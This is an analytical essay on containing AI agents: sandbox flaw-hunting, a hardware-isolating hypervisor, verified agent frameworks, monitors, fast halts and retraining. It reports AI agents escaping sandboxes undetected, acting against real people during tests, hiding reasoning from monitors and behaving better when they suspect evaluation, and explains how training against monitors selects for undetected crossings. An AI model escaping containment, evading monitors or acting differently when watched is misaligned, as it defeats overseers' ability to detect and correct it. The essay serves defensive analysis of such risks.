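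In 2026 AI made the search for security flaws much faster, and the best-documented results come from the web browser Firefox. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. Two releases later, the first search with Claude Mythos Preview had found another 271. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla made a total of 423 security fixes in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

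The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, who called the defects "finite" and expected defenders to "finally find them all". Mozilla had also seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. If that holds, better models will mostly find familiar kinds of flaws faster, and there may be no deeper kind that only they can find.

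AI models were still finding security flaws in Firefox in autumn. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports that a single release at the end of October fixed 167 flaws. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that a newer OpenAI model had found 81.

Neither the rise from 22 to 271 nor the fall from 271 to 81 shows whether Firefox's flaws are running out, because the models differed, the searches may have covered different code, and every Firefox release adds new code that may contain flaws. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, treats the question as still open. It also reports that disclosures of software flaws more than doubled in 2026, and that disclosures of old, severe flaws rose several-fold. Defenders evidently started with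 a large backlog, which they could exhaust or which could keep growing as models improve.

*AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that Firefox's engineers now spend 27 per cent of their effort on security repairs, up from about 10 per cent a year earlier, and that Google's Chrome repaired a record 429 flaws in June. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, 2026) argues that finding flaws has become cheap and that checking, repairing and shipping are now the bottleneck. Delay is dangerous because a published repair can help attackers before users receive it, as Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. A containment team faces less of this danger than a browser maker because it can install a repair in its own sandboxes the same day. In ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026),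 Josh Aas says he doesn't know whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall.

A team can learn more by estimating how many flaws remain in a sandbox than by counting repairs. Two models search the same frozen sandbox, and the overlap between their findings gives the estimate. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one model finds 100 flaws and a different one finds 80, of which 60 are the same, the estimated total is 100 × 80/60, or about 133. The two searches together found 120, so about 13 remain. The estimate is too low if both models overlook the same flaws, so it works best with models that differ a lot. If a new model later finds many more than 13 new flaws, the estimate was too low.

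Emptying the pool is therefore most plausible for a small sandbox that rarely changes. An agent that needs new tools every month will keep adding to η, however good the search becomes.

### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor that exposes much less. In an ordinary virtual machine, the guest and the hypervisor take turns on the same processor, and traces of one can leak to the other. Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate processor cores with separate memory, and no wiring connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor can pause the model, read its memory and stop it from creating new program code. The model can reach a network, a disk or a graphics processor only by sending a request through a port, a channel that the hypervisor monitors and controls.

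The hypervisor doesn't share its cores with the model, so it can leave out much of what makes ordinary hypervisors complicated. Mickens and colleagues want engineers to keep it small enough to prove mathematically that it is free of several common kinds of error. Guillotine also blocks connections to other Guillotine systems, so contained models can't link up directly to improve one another.

If the hypervisor fails or detects something wrong, the system can move through six levels of isolation, the last of which is the physical destruction of the hardware. Seven administrators oversee the system. At least five must agree to loosen the isolation, but three are enough to tighten it. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of deceiving each administrator, independently of the others, it has about a 1 in 5,700 chance of deceiving at least five. It would also need to deceive five to prevent a tightening,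 because any three it hadn't deceived could still vote to tighten. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that one false story convinces everybody, the chance of deceiving at least five rises to about 1 in 100. Seven administrators who work in the same office and read the same reports may therefore provide much less protection than seven who judge independently.

Guillotine's hardware isolation resembles the snakes' large jump in resistance, because slightly more ability doesn't help the agent where no wire exists. The pressure to improve against that barrier should therefore fade. But the system still needs ports, since a model with no inputs or outputs would be useless. Someone or something has to judge what passes through them, and Mickens and colleagues leave this to a misbehaviour detector without specifying how it works. The contest over the hardware will therefore probably settle, while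 the one over the detector continues.

Mickens and colleagues present Guillotine as a design, without test results. They also assume that the attacker is a finished model in use, whereas OpenAI's worst failures of 2026 happened during training and testing. A company would have to isolate its training systems too, and the extra hardware and delay might matter more there. Because Guillotine makes a model more expensive to run, Mickens and colleagues want laws to require it for dangerous models and to reduce the legal liability of companies that comply. Without such laws, a company that adopted Guillotine would have higher costs than competitors that didn't.

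### Containment verification

Alfonseca and colleagues thought that mathematical proofs about software could not help contain a superintelligence, because its program and inputs would be too complex. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) avoid this problem by verifying the agent framework, the ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions, without proving anything about the AI itself.

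The framework accepts only certain types of action, such as reading a file or calling a tool. The proof treats the AI as a procedure whose code is left unspecified and which may return any action of those types at any moment. The proof has to hold for every action the AI could return, whether the AI is stupid, brilliant or malicious, and even if it knows all of the framework's code.

Suppose that a framework lets an agent read at most 100 files, all from one folder. Before each read, the framework checks that the file is in the folder and that the number of reads so far is below 100. After the read, it adds one to the count. The count starts at 0, and no step can take it past 100 because the framework refuses any read once the count reaches 100. So we can be sure that no sequence of requests will lead to a 101st read, without having to predict what the agent will ask for.

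Moon and Varshney write the general rule as

Π(s, a, e, s′)

where s is the state of the framework before a step, a is the action the agent chooses, e is the resulting effect on the outside world, and s′ is the state afterwards. They first prove that the rule holds for every possible sequence of actions in a simplified model of the framework. Then they prove that each step of the detailed model matches a step of the simplified one in a way that preserves the rule. Together these guarantee the rule at every step, for any agent.

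They applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework with four types of action. The proof covers rules that let the agent read only inside its workspace, call only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and a program called Dafny checked each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. All the proofs for two example workflows succeeded.

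In one of those successes, part of what was proved was trivially true. When the AI that wrote the specification could see the workflow's code, it left a field blank because the template didn't fit. A rule that no forbidden file appears on a list is true whenever the list is empty, even if the agent has read forbidden files. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three checks that Moon and Varshney had added to catch bad specifications. A team that relies on such a proof has to read the specification to know what was proved.

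The proof also leaves several things out:

| Outside the proof | How containment could still fail |
|---|---|
| Other routes to the outside world | The agent causes an effect without going through the framework |
| The operating system, hardware and timing | A flaw lies beneath the verified software |
| Whether the rule is the right one | The framework obeys a rule that permits something dangerous |
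| The meaning of what the agent writes | The agent lies to or manipulates people through permitted messages |

Moon and Varshney therefore recommend a sandbox underneath the verified framework. They mention a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly ten years and that no proof about the framework would have revealed.

Within its scope, containment verification is the clearest example of an arms race that settles. A more capable agent is no more likely to break the verified rule than a less capable one, so defenders have no reason to keep strengthening it. Nagaraj and Lee's model favours this kind of lasting prevention. The agent can still gain by finding a route that the proof does not cover, so the overall probability of a breach may depend almost entirely on the underlying sandbox.

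The guarantee is also more useful when the list of permitted actions is short. A framework with four types of action can have precise rules. If the agent can run any command on the computer, as many coding agents need to, the proof still holds but no longer excludes much.

### Usefulness lost to isolation

Alfonseca and colleagues note that the most secure box could make an AI useless. In practice, a company moves towards or away from that extreme one permission at a time. Anthropic wrote in May that a year earlier it would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May that level of access was routine, and Anthropic said its developers were more productive for it.

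Anthropic divides the risk into the chance of a failure and its "blast radius", the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but agents' wider access and greater ability keep increasing the potential damage. For example, serious failures could fall from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 10,000 while the damage from each rises from $10,000 to $1 million. The breach record would then look ten times better, but the average loss per task would have risen from $10 to $100.

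Anthropic's products fall at different points on this scale. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. It can do little damage there, but it can't reach the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions. Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer and is much more useful because it can reach the files and programs there.

Good isolation can sometimes make an agent more useful. Claude Code at first asked permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic then added a sandbox that allows changes inside the workspace and blocks the network by default, which cut permission requests by 84 per cent. The agent could work with fewer interruptions because the sandbox limited the damage it could do.

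Convenience can lead developers to isolate an agent less. The first version of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so the product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that decides what to do next out of the virtual machine, but the code that the agent writes still runs inside it. Anthropic judged that this change made little difference to security. The virtual machine also prevented customers' security software from seeing what the agent was doing.

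Each further restriction tends to prevent more useful work than the last. The benefit of loosening a restriction is visible every day, while the benefit of keeping it may be that a breach never happens. A company can therefore weaken isolation that works without any sign that the agent has improved. A proof about four types of action has to be redone when someone adds a fifth, and connecting a new tool to a sandbox adds unsearched code, even if two models have already searched the rest exhaustively.

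## Judge proposals to monitor, halt and retrain the agent

Because companies loosen isolation to get more work out of their agents, they also need measures for the attempts that isolation doesn't stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* lists the three kinds of safeguard that OpenAI combines. Security measures limit what a model can reach, alignment makes harmful actions less likely, and monitoring detects the ones that happen anyway. Each works on a different part of the repeated-attempts sum. The expected number of irreversible breaches is

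n × p × (1 − r)

where n is the number of attempts, p is the breach probability of each, and r is the share of breaches that the team reverses in time. Isolation lowers p. Retraining is meant to lower n by making the agent try less often. Monitoring and halting mainly lower 1 − r, the share of breaches that the team fails to reverse.

### What a monitor selects for

A monitor reviews an agent's actions and sometimes the reasoning it writes as it plans. Developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). When the monitor raises an alarm, the team can block the action or stop the agent. The team can also use the alarms in training by lowering the agent's reward whenever the monitor catches it crossing a limit.

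Training a model against a monitor can select for crossings that the monitor misses, even though it seems the obvious way to teach the model to behave. In the same way, reed warblers that throw out odd-looking eggs have left cuckoos whose eggs look like the warblers' own.

Suppose that 110 of every 10,000 training runs cross a limit at first, 100 of them openly and 10 in ways that the monitor rarely recognises. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the open crossings and 10 per cent of the hidden ones. In each round of training, uncaught crossings become 1.5 times as common relative to ordinary runs, because crossing earns extra reward. If the team penalises caught crossings, they become a fifth as common. These invented numbers give the following results per 10,000 runs:

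| | Crossings | Alarms | Undetected crossings | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 110 | 91 | 19 | 83% |
| After five rounds, alarms lower the reward | 49 | 5 | 44 | 11% |
| After five rounds, monitor kept out of training | 779 | 644 | 135 | 83% |

With the penalty, undetected crossings more than double and make up nearly all the crossings that remain. The team may still think it has solved the problem, because alarms fall by 94 per cent.

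If the team keeps the monitor out of training, hidden crossings have no advantage over open ones, so the monitor still catches 83 per cent of all crossings. But crossing a limit still earns extra reward, so it spreads faster than it would with the penalty. The advantage is that 644 alarms are hard to overlook, and the team can stop the training and remove whatever made crossing a limit worthwhile. If the team ignored the alarms, it would be worse off than if it had trained against them.

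Keeping the monitor out of training reduces the pressure to avoid alarms but doesn't remove it. A company that rejects models that trigger many alarms still selects for models that trigger few, whether or not they behave better. This selection is much weaker than training because the company compares only a few finished models. An alarm that ends a training run early may also stop that run from earning reward, which has the same effect as a penalty.

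The problem is most serious for monitors that read a model's reasoning. OpenAI measures how easy its models are to monitor during training and before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. If training penalised the written intention, the model could learn to leave it out and cheat anyway. In The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that even without such training, a model's reasoning doesn't always reflect its motives accurately.

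### Are agents getting harder to monitor?

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked several properties that help monitors catch AI agents. They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives figures from this work at AISI.

One property is how much a model has to write down to solve a problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a subject out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

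In another test, AISI had models try to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of its runs. When it tried to leave the weakest sandbox, it got out without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. A newer model, whose developer AISI did not name, did so in 32 per cent. If Mythos 5.2 refused equally often in every sandbox, it left the weakest one undetected in about 16 per cent of its runs there. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off.

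These results don't show that training against monitors caused the decline. A model that can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, or get out of a sandbox in fewer steps, will be harder to monitor even if no monitor ever affected its reward. If greater capability is the cause, the defenders would be in a one-sided race, and leaving monitors out of training would help only a little.

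More encouragingly, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A stronger sandbox may therefore also make the monitor more effective, because an agent that has to do more to escape gives the monitor more to detect.

Present evidence suggests that monitoring leads to escalation, with each new generation of agents requiring a better monitor. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Monitors also use computing power, and OpenAI put the overhead of its new safety monitoring at 20 per cent. A time-shift test could change this assessment. If one unchanged monitor caught the same share of attempts by several successive models, and the team had kept it out of their training, the contest would look much closer to settling.

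### Stopping an agent within 35 seconds

An alarm achieves little if nobody can stop the agent. In August, according to eWeek, OpenAI announced that it would halt any process that triggered a security alert unless staff could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that when a research agent escaped in September, the alarm reached reviewers quickly, but the agent still ran for two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch had failed.

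OpenAI's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets out the measures now in place. Not all of them date from the September escape. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after the July breach of Hugging Face, and that after September it added blocks in two independent layers. The measures lower different terms of the sum:

| Measure | Term it lowers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
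| No live internet connection during frontier training | p | An agent has to get through more layers to reach anything outside |
| Teams of the strongest models continually test the containment | p | Staff can repair a weakness before an agent in training finds it |
| Monitors cover all use of frontier models in research | 1 − r | Staff can reverse only the breaches they know about |
| A job stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet | 1 − r and n | The breach has less time to do harm, and the agent makes no further attempts |
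| Model output stops within 35 seconds of an order | 1 − r and n | As above, for any job that staff decide to stop |

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system behind the 35-second halt. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room goes down, model output stops too. This makes the defence hard to adapt to, since an agent that disabled it would halt itself.

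Stopping at the first alarm can greatly reduce n, the number of attempts, even with a poor monitor. An agent that makes 1,000 attempts, each with a breach probability of 0.001, has a 63 per cent chance of a breach. If the monitor detects only one in ten failed attempts and the team stops the agent for good at the first detection, the chance falls to about 1 per cent, because the agent makes only about ten attempts on average. But if the team restarts the same agent after every halt, 100 restarts bring the chance back to 63 per cent. A halt therefore helps most when the team changes something before restarting the agent.

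The effect on 1 − r depends on the whole delay, and the final 35 seconds may be a small part of it. Suppose that a breach becomes irreversible after ten hours on average, that this time and the team's response time both vary randomly, and that stopping the agent is enough to reverse the breach.

| Response | Average time until the agent stops | Breaches that become irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| As in September | 150 minutes | 20% |
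| Alarm after 15 minutes, review 3 minutes later, immediate order to stop | 18.6 minutes | 3.0% |
| Alarm after 15 minutes, automatic order to stop | 15.6 minutes | 2.5% |
| Alarm after 1 minute, automatic order to stop | 1.6 minutes | 0.3% |

The faster halt brings most of the improvement over September, and detection accounts for nearly all the remaining delay. OpenAI is working towards cutting the 35 seconds to zero, but that would make almost no difference unless the alarms also came much sooner.

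The strictest of these limits apply only to research. When OpenAI releases a model to its own staff, the model can reach the internet, the company's messaging system and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and relies more on alignment and monitoring afterwards. The number of attempts can also rise sharply. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, and its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

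Halting an agent doesn't stop agents from improving, so it can't end the race by itself. The race may instead settle into an equilibrium in which breaches continue but the team reverses nearly all of them. This lasts only while the team can respond much faster than an agent can do harm. If agents became able to do something irreversible within a minute or two of getting out, an alarm that took 15 minutes would be too late, and the team would have to rely on isolation again. If the team regularly staged breaches and published the times from breach to alarm and from alarm to halt, the results would show which side was gaining.

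### Can the defenders see a breach?

All these calculations assume that an alarm eventually comes. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an essay published by the Institute for Security and Technology, that this is the weak point, because "we can't contain or control what we can't see". AI companies tightened their containment quickly after the breakouts of summer 2026, but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

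The argument matters because when nobody detects a breach, staff have no reason to use the 35-second halt, they don't make a repair in response, and the breach isn't counted in the breach rate. If one breach in ten never sets off an alarm, at least a tenth of breaches won't be reversed, however fast the halt is.

AISI's own record partly supports Verma. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents acted against real people during one of them. Real-time monitoring was among the changes it promised to make before resuming. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly. More broadly, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AI progress has outpaced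 several of the practices used to oversee it.

OpenAI's September alarm is evidence against Verma's objection, since it came within 15 minutes when earlier activity had gone on for weeks. But one detected breach can't show how many others a monitor missed. A better test would be to stage many kinds of breaches without telling the monitoring staff, then measure what share they find. If that share rose with each new generation of agents, Verma's objection would be much weaker.

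### Retraining and the fall from 39 to 3 per cent

Retraining tries to remove the attacker's motive. Anthropic's recent models seem to show that it can work. The company placed them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used files or credentials from outside it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports these rates:

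| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39 to about 3 per cent is far too large to dismiss. The difference between the last two models is too small to mean much, so the rate may have stopped falling.

The models did not become less able to get out. In a test on 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5 found 81.3 per cent. Retraining therefore seems to have lowered n while p was rising. As a rough estimate using AISI's results, if the share of attempts that succeed unnoticed rose from 15 to 45 per cent while the rate of attempts fell from 39 to 3.1 per cent, the product fell from about 5.9 to 1.4 per cent. That is a reduction of about three quarters, compared with about nine tenths for the rate of attempts alone. The true reduction in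 the product could be smaller, because the two organisations used different tests and AISI's earlier models were below 15 per cent.

A bigger doubt is whether the models behave the same way outside tests. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In 96 per cent of cases in AISI's tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

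The problem is easy to express in a formula. If a is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, s is how often it crosses the limit when it does, and u is how often it crosses when it doesn't, the measured rate is

a × s + (1 − a) × u

If the model also suspected a test in 96 per cent of the scenarios in Anthropic's test, a measured rate of 3.1 per cent would fit a model that crosses the limit 3.1 per cent of the time whether or not it suspects a test. It would also fit one that never crosses the limit when it suspects a test but does so 78 per cent of the time when it doesn't, since 0.04 × 0.78 is about 0.031. If the model had suspected a test in only half the scenarios, it could have crossed the limit in at most 6.2 per cent of the others. The more often a model suspects a test, the less a low overall rate limits how often it might cross the limit when it doesn't suspect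 one.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, so its suspicion doesn't prove that it is pretending. But 凤凰网 reports that AISI found models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether anyone was monitoring them, so pretence is a real possibility.

Retraining could produce this difference. If developers penalise crossings only in situations that look like tests, a model that recognises those situations and behaves well only in them earns as much reward as one that behaves well everywhere. The test then acts like a monitor in training, and it misses the cases it doesn't resemble. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report a related view among AI safety researchers, that alignment will get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Their essay looks for a middle ground between those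 researchers and cybersecurity specialists.

Behaviour with real consequences is a useful check, but there is little of it to study. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 11 and 35 per cent. The observed rate is somewhat below the 39 per cent in the weakened sandbox, so Anthropic's test doesn't seem to have hidden a much worse problem in Mythos 5. However, the tasks were different. A similar comparison for Mythos 5.2 would be more informative because that model so often suspects it is being tested.

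Developers can use failures in actual use to improve their tests. In July OpenAI said that limited use by its own staff had revealed failures in a long-running model that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and improved the model's alignment. It also replays records of real programming work to see how a new model behaves, which should make it harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

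Retraining is the only one of these schemes that could end the arms race by removing the attacker. If the model no longer tried to cross its limits, the defenders would reach their optimum while losing little of the model's usefulness. But a model that has adapted to the tests could produce the same low rates, and the race would then continue where the defenders can't see it. The case for retraining would be much stronger if rates stayed near 3 per cent in situations that models could not tell from ordinary work, and if they remained that low in new models with greater abilities.

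### Safe-by-coevolution

In *R²AI*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose using the arms race as a defence. They argue that any fixed safeguard will eventually meet a threat its designers did not foresee, so safety has to keep adapting as capability grows. They model this approach, which they call "safe-by-coevolution", on the immune system, which builds protection through repeated contact with germs.

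The proposed system has a fast part that filters routine threats and a slow part that reasons about difficult ones. A simulated attacker probes both, and a verifier checks whether their responses stay within defined safety limits. Failures go into further training, along with new threats from real use. Over time, the fast part takes over safeguards that at first needed slow reasoning, which should reduce the computation they need. If the system goes beyond its limits, the developers halt it, redefine the limits and rebuild from a version they can verify.

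The long-term guarantee rests on two hypotheses. Let A(t) be the AI system after t upgrades and M the set of systems that meet the safety limits. The first hypothesis is that developers can build some starting system that belongs to M. The second is that a safe system can always be upgraded safely:

if A(t) is in M, then A(t + 1) is in M

If both hypotheses are true, every later system is safe by induction. But the second assumes that each safe system leads to another safe one, which is hard to achieve. If each upgrade has a 99 per cent chance of staying within the limits, the chance that 100 upgrades all do is only 37 per cent. For lasting safety, the risk from each upgrade would have to shrink fast enough for the total risk to stay small, and the proposal gives no reason to expect that.

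There is still a good case for continual adaptation. It finds weaknesses before real attackers do, and it doesn't depend on one design staying sound for years. The verifier also rechecks old weaknesses, which should help prevent the loops that formed in Core War when programs faced only their latest opponent. OpenAI similarly has its strongest models test its containment, and in November it announced that outside researchers would also use its models to challenge its defences.

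The main objection is that the proposal accepts an endless race. Sun and colleagues want the simulated attacker to escalate as the system improves, so that training never becomes too easy. The defenders would then have to keep improving their defences indefinitely, and a team that ran short of money or time would fall behind. The verifier also takes part in training, so the system may learn to satisfy the verifier in unsafe ways, as it could with any other monitor.

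Sun and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the comparison with immunity, since a single failure of an advanced AI system might be irreversible. Halting and rebuilding can help only if someone notices the failure while there is still something to rebuild from.

Safe-by-coevolution therefore points to permanent escalation. At best, the breach rate stays steady while both sides keep improving, which may be acceptable for failures the team can reverse. This judgment would change if the simulated attacker kept getting more capable but found fewer new weaknesses each round, until even a much stronger attacker found none. The proposal would also be better if developers put a small, fixed barrier around the adapting system, so that losing one round did not let the agent out.
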